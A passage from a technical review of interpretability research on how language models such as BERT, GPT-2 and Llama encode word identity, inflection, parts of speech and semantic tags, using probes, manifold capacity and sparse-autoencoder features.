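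In masked vectors, the capacity of parts of speech, semantic tags and entity types rose by about the same proportion as that of words. Mamou and colleagues suggest that BERT uses information about the category to predict the hidden word. Alternatively, once a vector encodes a guess at the word, every label that depends on the word may become easier to separate. Capacity measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

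Fine-tuning BERT on part-of-speech tagging also made the word clouds easier to separate in unmasked vectors and harder to separate in masked ones. The fine-tuning data contained no masked words, and a word is a strong clue to its part of speech, so this training may have led BERT to preserve the input word at the expense of predicting missing ones.

### Lexeme and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani split word identity into two parts. The *lexeme* is the word's base form, which "walk" and "walked" share. The *inflection* is its grammatical form, such as the past tense that "walked" shares with "jumped". To predict each part, they trained a linear probe and a two-layer probe with 64 hidden units, on 25 models and six languages. The English data has 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 7,848 lexemes and eight inflections.

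The table gives the linear probe's percentage accuracy in English at five depths. Microsoft's DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama are left-to-right models like GPT-2.

| Model | Label | Layer 0 | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | Lexeme | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
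| GPT-2 XL | Lexeme | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lexeme | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| BERT Base | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |

Lexemes become harder to recover with depth, while the score for inflection stays at about 90% or higher in every layer. Most of the inflection score is already present at layer 0, because an English word's ending often shows its inflection. In BERT, context adds at most about four points.

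Li and Subramani point out that predicting lexemes is much harder than predicting inflections. A linear probe on BERT's 768 dimensions needs about six million weights for all the lexemes, but only about six thousand for the eight inflections. Always guessing "singular" would get 36% of the inflections right. Most errors on both tasks involve rare categories, and thousands of lexemes are rare. The number of lexemes is the same at every layer, so difficulty alone can't cause the decline across layers. But a harder task may be more sensitive to a small loss of information, which could make lexemes appear to fade faster than inflection.

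Part of the decline may also come from a change in how the vectors encode the lexeme. In BERT, the two-layer probe's lead over the linear one grows from 4.8 points at layer 0 to 15.5 at three quarters of the depth, so some of the information that the linear probe can no longer extract is still in the vectors. In Llama's last layer, though, the two-layer probe scores 56.8, below the linear probe's 74.9. Its 64 hidden units may be too few for thousands of lexemes, which makes it a poor test of what the vectors still contain.

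#### Selectivity in six languages

Inflection selectivity is mostly between 40 and 60 points. In BERT it rises from 34.8 at layer 0 to 60.9 at the last layer. Accuracy on the real labels rises by only 1.7 points, while accuracy on the control task's random labels falls from 58.6% to 34.2%, so the rise in selectivity mostly reflects how much harder it becomes to identify the word.

Li and Subramani describe lexeme selectivity as close to zero, although most of their English values in layers above 0 are between 10 and 18 points. They conclude that the high lexeme accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. However, the control task is unusually similar to the lexeme task. In both, the probe has to identify the word form and recall its label, but in the lexeme task it can sometimes apply what it learned from "walk" to "walked". This helps more when a lexeme has more forms.

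The results for Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model from Alibaba, mostly fit this explanation. Accuracy (in per cent) and selectivity (in points) are for the linear probe.

| Language | Word forms per lexeme | Lexeme accuracy, layer 0 | One quarter | Last layer | Selectivity, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | 88.3 | 98.3 | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| German | 1.32 | 48.0 | 94.2 | 65.1 | 10.4 |
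| English | 1.49 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 12.1 |
| French | 1.77 | 54.1 | 94.3 | 71.4 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 31.5 | 96.0 | 69.6 | 21.8 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 53.1 | 97.4 | 77.7 | 0.3 |

Selectivity rises with the number of forms per lexeme in every language except Turkish, which has by far the smallest corpus. Chinese words barely inflect, so the two tasks are almost identical and selectivity has to be near zero whatever the model encodes. Near-zero lexeme selectivity is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to group the forms of a word.

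Accuracy at layer 0 is low in four of the languages because Li and Subramani used the vector of a word's last token, which at that layer contains nothing about the earlier tokens. If the tokenizer splits a Russian word into a stem and an ending, the probe receives information only about the ending. A quarter of the way up the model, self-attention has combined information from the tokens and accuracy reaches 96%, so the identity of a split word first becomes easier to recover and then harder in later layers.

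#### Where the word is stored, and when it fades in training

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total, called the *residual stream*, can therefore preserve the word's identity even if the layers add no information about it. Li and Subramani probed the residual stream and the self-attention output separately. In the middle layers, probes identified the lexeme with about 20% to 40% accuracy from the attention output and 60% to 90% from the residual stream. This is consistent with attention mainly bringing in context while the residual stream retains the word.

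They also probed versions of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B that the developers had saved during training. Inflection accuracy was high in the earliest versions and hardly changed. Lexeme accuracy was highest early on and then declined, although lexeme selectivity rose gradually. The decline suggests that models learn to discard word identity. This agrees with the result for the random-weight version of BERT, in which the capacity for visible words stayed about the same at every layer.

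In a third experiment, Li and Subramani tried to change a word's inflection by *steering*. They took the difference between the average vectors of two inflections, such as "-ing" and "-ed" forms, and added it to the vector of a word like "jumped". In most models and layers, the predicted inflection changed in at least 98% of cases. DeBERTa was the exception, with a sudden drop at about three quarters of its depth. But their own linear probe made the predictions, and moving a vector far enough from one class average towards another will usually take it across the probe's flat boundary between them. The experiment shows that inflections differ along consistent directions, but not that the model would then treat "jumped" as "jumping".

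### A dip in the middle layers

In the English table, lexeme accuracy falls steadily across the layers of BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2, but in Gemma it falls until halfway, partly recovers and then falls again. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to predict the exact input token instead of the lexeme. It reports the same pattern as in Gemma for Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to produce sentence vectors, with accuracy high in the early layers and lowest around the middle.

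The cause of the dips in lexeme accuracy is unclear. They do not consistently coincide with compression of the vectors, which might leave little room for word identity. A single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, but accuracy falls steadily in GPT-2 and Pythia instead of dipping. It dips in Gemma 2, which does not show this compression.

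Voita and colleagues found a recovery of word identity in the top layers of their own network and checked it with a second method. They mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words most similar to it at layer 0, such as "is" with "are", "was" and "were", and counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. This test also showed the recovery. BERT's lexeme scores do not, but the two tests may disagree because of the task as well as the network, since distinguishing a common word from ten similar ones is much easier than picking one lexeme out of thousands.

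A word can still influence the vectors where probe accuracy dips. Rizwan and colleagues also compared vectors for whole sentences, using a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a distractor that reused most of its words but meant something else. A model passed if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures were most common at about the depth where linear probes identified tokens least accurately, so shared words can evidently still make two sentence vectors similar there.

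### Separating the word from its class

Probes and capacity show how well words can be told apart, but not how much of a vector belongs to the word and how much to its grammatical class. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured this for words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. For each word $i$ and class $c$, they averaged the vectors of all its occurrences and split the average into four parts:

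$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all the words and both classes. The *item* part, $\alpha(\text{walk})$, is what "walk" has in common across its noun and verb uses. The *class* part, $\beta(\text{verb})$, is what all the words have in common when they are verbs. The *item-in-class* part, $\gamma(\text{walk}, \text{verb})$, is whatever remains, and is specific to "walk" as a verb. If it were zero for every word, the step from noun to verb would be the same for all of them:

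$$M[i,\text{verb}] - M[i,\text{noun}] = \beta(\text{verb}) - \beta(\text{noun})$$

They used 78 English word forms that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and 49 nouns that occur at least ten times each as a subject and an object. They estimated each part on two halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common, so that chance differences between sentences would not inflate the estimates. The six models, which all process text from left to right, were three sizes of Pythia and three of OPT-BabyLM, a family trained on the kind of text available to children.

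The table gives each part's percentage of the squared length at the last layer of the largest model in each family. The percentages exclude $\mu$.

| Classes | Model | Item | Class | Item-in-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3 | 4.9 | 10.8 |
| Noun and verb | Pythia 1.4B | 67.0 | 8.4 | 24.6 |
| Subject and object | OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 89.4 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Subject and object | Pythia 1.4B | 82.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

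The item part is the largest in all six models. At layer 0 it accounts for nearly everything, and the item-in-class part is below 1%. The class and item-in-class parts both grow with depth, as the model incorporates the context that distinguishes "a walk" from "they walk". By the last layer, the item-in-class part is 10% to 25% for nouns and verbs and is larger than the class part in every model.

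These shares are for averaged vectors, and averaging hides most of the variation between sentences. In individual vectors at the last layer, the item part accounts for 19% to 38% of the variation, the class part for 1% to 3% and the item-in-class part for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% depends on the particular context.

Houghton and colleagues also measured how much the parts share directions. Less than 1% of the item part lies along the class direction, so removing that direction would leave word identity almost intact. The item-in-class part overlaps more with the other two. For nouns and verbs, 11% to 24% of it lies in directions that the item and class parts occupy, compared with 2% to 6% expected by chance. For subjects and objects, the overlap is 7% to 18%.

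The item-in-class part also contains information about the class. After removing the class direction that all the words share, the researchers trained a separate probe for each word to distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses. Accuracy averaged 90% in the largest OPT-BabyLM and 94% in the largest Pythia, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary part-of-speech probe uses one set of weights for all verbs, so it may miss some of this word-specific information.

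The item-in-class part might just be left over from the preceding words, since "walk" follows different words as a noun and as a verb. Houghton and colleagues tested this by predicting it from the previous word's vector, using a linear map trained on other words, which accounted for only 8% to 21% of it at the last layer. The rest depends on how the model combines the context with the word. However, the item-in-class part need not reflect anything unusual about "walk" in English. When they trained small networks on artificial languages with no item-in-class effects, the nonlinear networks often still developed a small item-in-class part.

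### What the word reveals about the other labels

The other four labels can all be partly predicted from the word alone. The Penn Treebank tag TO is the most extreme example, because it covers only the word "to", so its cloud contains only representations of that word. Giving each word its most frequent semantic tag is right 77.39% of the time, a figure that Mamou and colleagues take from Bjerva and colleagues. Names such as "London" are usually places, and with such clues the layer-0 probe reaches an F1 of 53.5 on entities. Even dependency depth is related to the word, since "the" normally attaches to a noun and so is almost never the root.

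A decline in capacity across the layers is therefore ambiguous in unmasked vectors. The capacity of semantic tags may fall because the underlying word clouds are merging, even as the model adds information about the tags from context. The noun and verb results show that both can happen in the same vectors, since the item part's share shrinks with depth while the class part's share grows.

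## Part of speech

Parts of speech are classes of words that behave alike in grammar. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines them by a word's grammatical relation to its neighbours and by the endings it takes, although nouns often name things and verbs often describe actions. In "London can face every storm", "storm" is a noun because it follows "every" and could take a plural "-s".

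The Penn Treebank's tags record inflection as well. They split verbs into six forms, including the base form (VB) and the present tense for every subject except the third person singular (VBP). The verb "face" is therefore VB in "London can face every storm" but VBP in "they face a fine". Universal Dependencies has only 17 tags and labels both uses VERB.

Liu and colleagues describe part-of-speech tagging as a test of "basic syntax". It can be called basic because a tag describes a single word without specifying which other words it attaches to, and because the immediate neighbours are usually enough to determine the tag. For example, the modal "can" shows that "face" is a base-form verb, whatever comes later. Putting "She said that" in front of the sentence would add one to the dependency depth of every word in it without changing their tags.

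### How well the word alone predicts the tag

In the Wall Street Journal text of the Penn Treebank, 86% of distinct words have only one part-of-speech tag. The other 14% include very common words such as "that", "back" and "set", and they make up 55% of the running text. However, one tag is usually far more likely than the rest for an ambiguous word. For example, "a" can be the name of a letter, but it is nearly always a determiner.

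Jurafsky and Martin report about 92% accuracy for the most-frequent-tag baseline, which gives every word its most common tag. The best taggers and people both reach about 97%, so context can add only about five points. If all the baseline's errors are on ambiguous words, it still tags about 85% of those correctly. A linear probe on BERT similarly scores about 90% at layer 0 and 97% at the best layer, so most of the score at any layer could come from the word form.

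Memorising the tag of each word is one way to get such a score, but vectors without context also place similar words together. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2016), in *Redefining part-of-speech classes with distributional semantic models*, trained word2vec vectors on the British National Corpus, about 98 million words of English. They then trained a linear classifier to predict 16 parts of speech from the vectors of the 10,000 most frequent words. On 17,000 rarer words that were not in its training data, the classifier reached an F-score of 0.91. It could not have memorised their tags, so it must have relied on what their vectors shared with those of other nouns or verbs. (The researchers did make the task easier by giving "love" the noun and "love" the verb separate vectors, so that no vector mixed two classes.)

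The best single vector dimension gave an F-score of only 0.22, so the information is spread over many dimensions. The mistakes were concentrated at the borders between classes. Nearly 30% were confusions between common and proper nouns, and about as many were between nouns and adjectives. "Hypertext", for instance, is a noun that often modifies other nouns, so it occurs in the same places as an adjective. Kutuzov and colleagues take this as evidence that parts of speech shade into one another. Borderline words probably also help explain why people agree with the annotation only about 97% of the time.

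### The test on ambiguous words

If the word form determines most tags, a fairer test of context should use words that can take more than one tag. For *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou and colleagues chose 25 words that each occur with at least three tags.

| Words | Tags |
|---|---|
| call, pay, face, show, buy, look | Noun, base-form verb, present-tense verb |
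| closed, estimated, proposed, continued, expected | Past tense, past participle, adjective |
| up, over, down, off | Preposition, adverb, particle |
| earlier, better, longer | Comparative adjective, comparative adverb, adverb |
| cut, set | Noun, base-form verb, past tense, past participle |
| back | Noun, adjective, adverb, particle |
| close | Noun, adjective, adverb, base-form verb |
| lower | Comparative adjective, comparative adverb, base-form verb |
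| come | Base-form verb, present-tense verb, past participle |
| half | Noun, determiner, predeterminer |

Some of these words are more ambiguous than others. All three tags of "come" are verb forms, so it would not be ambiguous with the 17 tags of Universal Dependencies. "Back" is an adjective in "a back seat", a noun in "a small building in the back" and an adverb in "twenty-one back then".

Mamou and colleagues used unmasked BERT vectors to measure the manifold capacity of part-of-speech classes made up of ambiguous words, and compared it with the capacity of classes drawn at random from the corpus. In the random sample, capacity fell across the layers as the clouds of vectors grew larger, spread in more directions and became more correlated. In the ambiguous sample, capacity rose and the other trends also reversed, with the strongest effect in the middle layers.

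Much of the difference comes from how well the classes are separated at layer 0. At that layer, "face" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb, apart from the effect of its position in the sentence. A class built from such words is hard to separate from the others until context changes their vectors. The random sample includes many words like "the", whose tag never changes and whose vectors are tightly clustered at layer 0. Classes built from these words start out well separated and lose this advantage as their vectors spread out.

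The researchers also projected the vectors of ambiguous words onto two dimensions. In the first layer, each word formed its own cluster, with its parts of speech mixed. In higher layers, each cluster spread out and the parts of speech separated within it. The separation weakened again near the top. The researchers suggest this is because BERT has to predict the word itself there, and the difference between its uses matters less for that task. This would fit Voita and colleagues' finding that word identity is recovered in the top layers of their own network.

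Houghton and colleagues found similar evidence in left-to-right models, where the word-specific difference between noun and verb uses is nearly absent at layer 0 and grows with depth.

The direction of the BERT result is more informative than its size. The capacities are relative to the first layer, so even a small rise looks large if the ambiguous classes start low. The two samples also contain different classes. The 25 words cover only 13 of the 33 tags, and none of those 13 is for pronouns, modals or proper nouns. The test is good evidence that BERT adds part-of-speech information when the word alone doesn't determine it, but not that ambiguous words end up better separated than ordinary ones.

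### Closed and open classes

Linguists call a part of speech *closed* if it rarely gains new members. English has few determiners and hardly ever acquires a new preposition. Nouns and verbs are *open* classes because people add new ones all the time, such as "iPhone" and "to fax".

Mamou and colleagues sorted their 33 tags into 16 open and 16 closed ones, and put the tag for foreign words in both lists. Most of the closed tags cover a handful of words, but the tag for numerals has no limit. The 50 vectors sampled for the tag TO all represent one word, while the 50 for singular nouns may represent nearly 50 different words.

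The closed classes behaved much like single words. They were well separated at layer 0, but their radius and dimension grew in higher layers, and their contribution to capacity dropped sharply. The open classes were poorly separated at layer 0 and changed little.

To check whether the number of words accounts for this, Mamou and colleagues calculated the relative change in capacity for each class,

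$$\frac{X_{12} - X_1}{X_1}$$

where $X_1$ is its value at the first layer and $X_{12}$ its value at the last. The more distinct words a class had, the better its capacity held up. Radius and dimension showed the opposite relation, so they grew least in the classes with the most words. The same held for semantic tags. Mamou and colleagues conclude that context does most to counteract the spreading of word clouds in classes with many words.

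At least part of this correlation has a simpler explanation. A class with few words starts with a high capacity, which can fall further than that of a class with many words, which starts closer to the minimum. The correlation could therefore appear even if context added equally useful information to every class. This objection applies less to the ambiguous-word test, because a low starting capacity limits how far capacity can fall but does not make it rise.

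### Why accuracy can rise while capacity falls

For an ordinary sample of words, BERT's capacity for parts of speech falls with depth, but probe accuracy rises from layer 0 to the middle layers. Mamou and colleagues reproduced both trends with one kind of classifier by changing only the amount of training data.

For each tag, they trained a linear support vector machine, which chooses the flat boundary with the widest margin, to separate the tag's vectors from all the others. They measured the share of the tag's test vectors that fell on the correct side. With unmasked vectors, this share rose across the layers when they trained on 80% of the data and tested on 20%, as in the results of Liu and colleagues, but fell when they trained on 10% and tested on 90%, as capacity does. With masked vectors, the share rose whatever the split.

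Mamou and colleagues attribute the conflict between accuracy and capacity to two simultaneous changes. The vectors for different parts of speech move apart within each word but become more entangled across all words. The first change can improve a probe's accuracy even while the second lowers capacity, which depends on all the vectors in each class.

The amount of training data plausibly determines which change has more effect on a probe:

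1. At layer 0, all the vectors of "the" are nearly the same. One labelled example is enough to classify the rest, so a small training set goes a long way.
2. The vectors of "face" are nearly the same too, whether it is a noun or a verb. More training data cannot help the classifier to distinguish them, which puts a ceiling on its accuracy.
3. In higher layers, context separates the noun and verb uses of "face", so a classifier can in principle exceed that ceiling. But the vectors of "the" have also spread out, and it takes more examples to find where each class ends.
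4. With 80% of the data, the classifier has enough examples to benefit from the new distinctions. With 10%, it loses more from the spreading than it gains.

If the classifiers used the same samples of 50 vectors per tag as the capacity measurements, the 10% training set would have had only 5 vectors per tag, or 165 in all. A flat boundary in 768 dimensions can almost always split 165 vectors into any two groups, so the training data would hardly constrain where the boundary goes. The 80% training set would have had 1,320 vectors.

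A smaller training set gives a probe less opportunity to memorise, which may make the result more trustworthy. Hewitt and Liang found that restricting the training data made part-of-speech probes on ELMo more selective. They cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400, and found settings that lowered accuracy on the random control tags far more than accuracy on the real ones. But even 400 sentences contain roughly 9,500 words, many times more than 165. A small training set also doesn't stop a probe from benefiting from words with a single tag, because the probe needs so few examples of each. This benefit is unusually large when every tag has the same number of examples and half the tags are closed classes.

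Neither split is correct, and a claim that one layer encodes parts of speech better than another holds only for a given amount of training data. Voita and Titov's online code partly avoids this problem because it adds up a probe's errors over increasingly large training sets.

### Training on the tags

Mamou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on tagging and measured capacity and F1 after different numbers of updates, using unmasked vectors. They appear to have measured capacity in the top layer, which feeds the tagger.

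| Updates | Capacity | Capacity relative to layer 0 | F1 on tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0903 | 61% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.0915 | 62% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0998 | 68% | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.1362 | 96% | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.2361 | 163% | 0.87 |

F1 rose first, from 0.04 to 0.34 in the first ten updates, while capacity barely changed. Capacity then more than doubled as F1 rose to 0.87. The output layer probably learned first, and the vectors changed only later. By the end, the tags were easier to separate at the top of the network than at layer 0, a reversal of the usual decline across layers.

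Fine-tuning on parts of speech also affected the other four labels:

| Label | Capacity, unmasked vectors | Capacity, masked vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Large rise | Little change |
| Word | Rise | Fall |
| Semantic tag | Rise | Small rise |
| Named entity | Rise | Fall |
| Dependency depth | Rise | Small rise |

Mamou and colleagues describe the rises in unmasked vectors as evidence that training on one label transfers to the others. This may be true, but the rise for words suggests that fine-tuning made BERT preserve more of the input word. Since the word is a clue to every label, that alone could account for the other rises.

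The results for masked vectors fit this explanation, since BERT barely improved at separating masked words by part of speech. It seems to have learned to tag visible words more than to infer a tag from context alone. The fall for entity types is also unsurprising, because the Penn tags do not distinguish people from places. "London" is tagged as a singular proper noun whether it refers to the city or the novelist.

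Models also learn parts of speech in ordinary training, without any labels. To find out when this happens, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, examined 19 saved versions of two Pythia models, from the first training step to step 143,000. For each version, they trained a linear probe to identify parts of speech and recorded which directions in the vector space it used. They then measured how sensitive the model's next-word prediction error was to changes along those directions.

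The measure starts from the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to a vector would increase the error fastest. Let $\pi_{\text{real}}$ be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the part-of-speech directions, and $\pi_{\text{control}}$ the share in the directions of a probe trained on random tags. Since both probes have the same number of tags, what the researchers call *Concept Energy* comes to

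$$\text{CE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{\pi_{\text{control}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the part-of-speech directions receive twice the share of the control directions.

In the larger model, Concept Energy was near zero at first. For most of the grammatical and semantic labels, including part of speech, it peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, in the first 1% of training. It then declined but stayed above zero, while probe performance generally kept rising or levelled off. Wang and colleagues also found that the first peak came before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of 12 labels in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. Next-word prediction thus seems to shape the part-of-speech directions mainly at the start of training. The later decline shows only that a smaller share of the gradient lies in those directions, not that the model stops using them.

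### Parts of speech in sparse-autoencoder features

The directions that a probe finds are those that best separate the labels it was given, so they may not be units that the model itself works with. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for finding units without using labels. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few *features* from a very large set. It approximates a vector $h$ as

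$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is the learned direction of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly all the $f_j$ are zero. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable property, which a single number in the original vector seldom does. If parts of speech were such properties, one feature might be active on all verbs and nothing else.

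Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, tested this idea on Llama 3 8B. They used an existing autoencoder that turns the model's 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, and applied it to layer 30, near the top of the network. Their text came from GUM, an English corpus that covers many genres and is labelled with the 17 Universal Dependencies part-of-speech tags. When the tokenizer split a word, they used its first token.

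For each tag, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish words with that tag from all others, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They ranked the features by weight, then took just enough of the top ones for 95% of the tag's words to activate at least one. Another classifier, trained only on the 498 different features in these groups, predicted all the tags at once. The table shows the results for nine tags, with feature counts calculated from percentages in the paper.

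| Part of speech | Class | Features for 95% coverage | F1 with the 498 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | Closed | 4 | 0.96 |
| Determiner | Closed | 11 | 0.94 |
| Preposition | Closed | 16 | 0.91 |
| Pronoun | Closed | 20 | 0.94 |
| Noun | Open | 34 | 0.90 |
| Verb | Open | 52 | 0.90 |
| Proper noun | Open | 60 | 0.83 |
| Adverb | Open | 72 | 0.81 |
| Adjective | Open | 81 | 0.85 |

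No tag corresponds to a single feature, although determiners and coordinating conjunctions each have one feature with a much higher weight than the rest. Rare tags were harder to recover: F1 was 0.52 for interjections and 0.24 for the leftover category X.

Overall accuracy with the 498 features was 87% in cross-validation. It dropped to 24% when the researchers replaced all of them with randomly chosen features, so the selection matters. In a separate comparison, a probe on the sparse features scored 88%, the same as a probe on layer 0, while a probe on the model's full layer-30 vectors scored 92%. The sparse features are a much more compact description than the vectors, but their overall score gives no evidence that they encode more about part of speech than the word form does. When the researchers gave each word a random tag, accuracy was 54%, so the probe was not just memorising arbitrary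 labels. That control doesn't test for context, however, because word forms that share a real tag also resemble one another.

#### Overlap between the groups

A word counts as covered if at least one feature in the group is active on it, even if that feature is also active on words with other tags. At least one of the 34 noun features is therefore active on nearly every noun, but these features may not be enough to distinguish nouns from other words. The classifier for nouns gave non-zero weights to 10,043 features, compared with 645 for coordinating conjunctions.

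On new text, most groups were still active on at least 95% of the words with their tag, but they were also active on many other words. Bondielli and colleagues calculated a distinctiveness score that would be 1 if every group responded only to its own tag, and 0.06 if all 17 groups responded equally to everything. The average was 0.27. Some of the overlap comes from ambiguity in English. Features for subordinating conjunctions also respond to prepositions, because words such as "after" and "since" can be either, and features for verbs respond to nouns such as "drink".

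The researchers also tested the features on simple sentences such as "There is a dog" and "I walk", counting a tag as predicted whenever any feature in its group was active. On average, this found 94% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the predicted tags were correct. Some of the wrong predictions came from features that respond to the first token of a text. These features were active on "I" in "I saw the cute cat", but on "1" when the researchers put "1." in front of the sentence. A feature that seems to detect pronouns may therefore be tracking position.

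The difference between closed and open classes agrees with the result for BERT, but Bondielli and colleagues warn against reading it as a difference in how abstractly the model represents the two kinds of class. A closed class has few word forms, so a few features that each respond to one form can cover it without a feature for the whole class. The activity of the determiner features was constant across test sentences where the determiner was always "the", and varied only across sentences that also had "a", "an" or no determiner.

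#### Stability across layers

Bondielli and colleagues repeated the analysis at layers 2 and 15. Macro F1 in the table is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the 17 tags.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in all groups together | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| Macro F1 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Average distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
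| Features for prepositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Features for subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| Features for nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Features for proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |

The total number of features and the accuracy hardly change with depth, and Bondielli and colleagues conclude that their findings should hold across the whole model. The groups for individual tags are much less stable. The group for prepositions shrinks by more than three quarters between layers 2 and 30, while the groups for nouns and proper nouns nearly triple. The researchers also describe distinctiveness as stable, but it doubles between layers 2 and 15, so the groups become more specific to their tags in the lower half of the network.

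Accuracy would also stay steady if the probes relied mostly on word form, since a probe on layer 0 already scores 88%. Repeating the analysis on ambiguous words such as "face" and "back" would show more clearly whether the features change with context from layer to layer.

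## Semantic tags

Part-of-speech tags describe how a word behaves in grammar, so they often give the same label to words with very different meanings. "Every storm passed", "no storm passed" and "some storm passed" differ in one word, and the Penn Treebank tags that word DT (determiner) in all three. In logical notation, though, the sentences have little in common:

$$\forall x\,(\text{storm}(x) \to \text{passed}(x))$$

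$$\neg\exists x\,(\text{storm}(x) \land \text{passed}(x))$$

$$\exists x\,(\text{storm}(x) \land \text{passed}(x))$$

A program that translates sentences into logic can't choose between these formulas if it only knows that the first word is a determiner. It could look up the word itself, but it would then need a separate list for every language, and "any" would still be ambiguous. Bjerva and colleagues designed semantic tags to supply the missing information. They also pointed out other groups of words that the Penn tags merge:

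| Words | Penn tag | Semantic tags |
|---|---|---|
| every, no, some | DT | Universal quantification, negation, existential quantification |
| this, that | DT | Near, far |
| "Sarah bought *herself* a book", "Sarah *herself* bought a book" | PRP | Reflexive, emphasising |
| dead, skilful, former | JJ | Intersective, subsective, privative |
| boxer, wheel | NN | Role, concept |

The three kinds of adjective support different conclusions. A dead surgeon is both dead and a surgeon. A skilful surgeon is skilful at surgery but not necessarily at other things, and a former surgeon is no longer a surgeon. Nouns for roles differ from nouns for concepts because one person can be both a boxer and a student, while nothing is both a wheel and a dog.

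Some distinctions between Penn tags make no difference to meaning. *One Model to Rule them all* (Bjerva, 2017) gives the example of present-tense verbs, which have one Penn tag in "she faces a fine" and another in "they face a fine", but the same semantic tag in both.

Most of the distinctions in the table don't require context, the exception being the one for "herself". "Every" and "no", for example, have different vectors at layer 0, so a probe can learn their tags without information about the rest of the sentence.

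### Two versions of the tagset

Bjerva and colleagues derived their tags from a corpus of the same texts in English, German, Dutch and Italian. The 2016 version has 75 tags in 13 groups, such as events, names, times and logical words. Abzianidze and Bos revised it a year later as version 0.7, which has 73 tags, also in 13 groups. By their count they dropped 15 tags and added 13. They cut the tags for events from 15 to 5, split quantities into exact ones ("two") and vague ones ("many"), and gave colours a tag of their own. They also merged the near and far demonstratives, so "this" and "that" now share a tag for pointing to a place. (The number 73 doesn't identify the version, because Bjerva's thesis counts 73 tags in the older set.)

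The tags help build the logical formulas in the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of English texts and their translations with a formula for each sentence. A word's semantic tag and syntactic category together select a template for its part of the formula. For a concept such as "storm", the template is a blank predicate that the word fills in. For "every", the template is the whole pattern with $\forall$, and the word doesn't appear in it. The project then transfers the formulas to the Dutch, German and Italian translations by matching up the words, so the tags have to work across languages.

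The semantic tagset also includes entity types. "London" gets the semantic tag GPE and the entity label B-GPE, and people, organisations, artefacts and events have their own semantic tags. Abzianidze and Bos say that semantic tagging subsumes the classification of named entities, though the two schemes divide text differently. Semantic tagging treats a name such as "European Union" as one token, so it needs no B and I prefixes, and it tags the day, month and year of a date separately. But because semantic tags include entity types, results for the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

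### Silver and gold labels

Bjerva and colleagues used two sets of labelled text. The larger has about 1.3 million words with *silver* labels, most of which a program assigned by applying hand-written rules to each word's manually corrected part of speech and entity type. The smaller has only 1,718 words, with *gold* labels that a person had checked. The researchers trained taggers on silver text and tested them on both kinds.

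| Tagger | Silver test, % correct | Gold test, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent-tag baseline | 84.64 | 77.39 |
| TnT, which uses statistics of three-tag sequences | 92.09 | 80.73 |
| Earlier recurrent network | 94.98 | 82.96 |
| Their network, using words and characters | 95.14 | 83.64 |

The best tagger scores 11.5 points lower on the gold test than on the silver test. Some of that drop may come from the change of text, but a tagger trained on silver labels also learns the mistakes of the rules that produced them. The new network's 0.68-point lead on the gold test amounts to about 12 words.

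*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* quotes a baseline of 77.39%, which is the accuracy on gold labels. This probably understates how well the word alone predicts the tag, because the baseline was trained on silver labels. Its accuracy on silver labels is 84.64%, and Abzianidze and Bos report 82.18% for version 0.7. All three figures are well below the about 92% for parts of speech, so context can add more for semantic tags.

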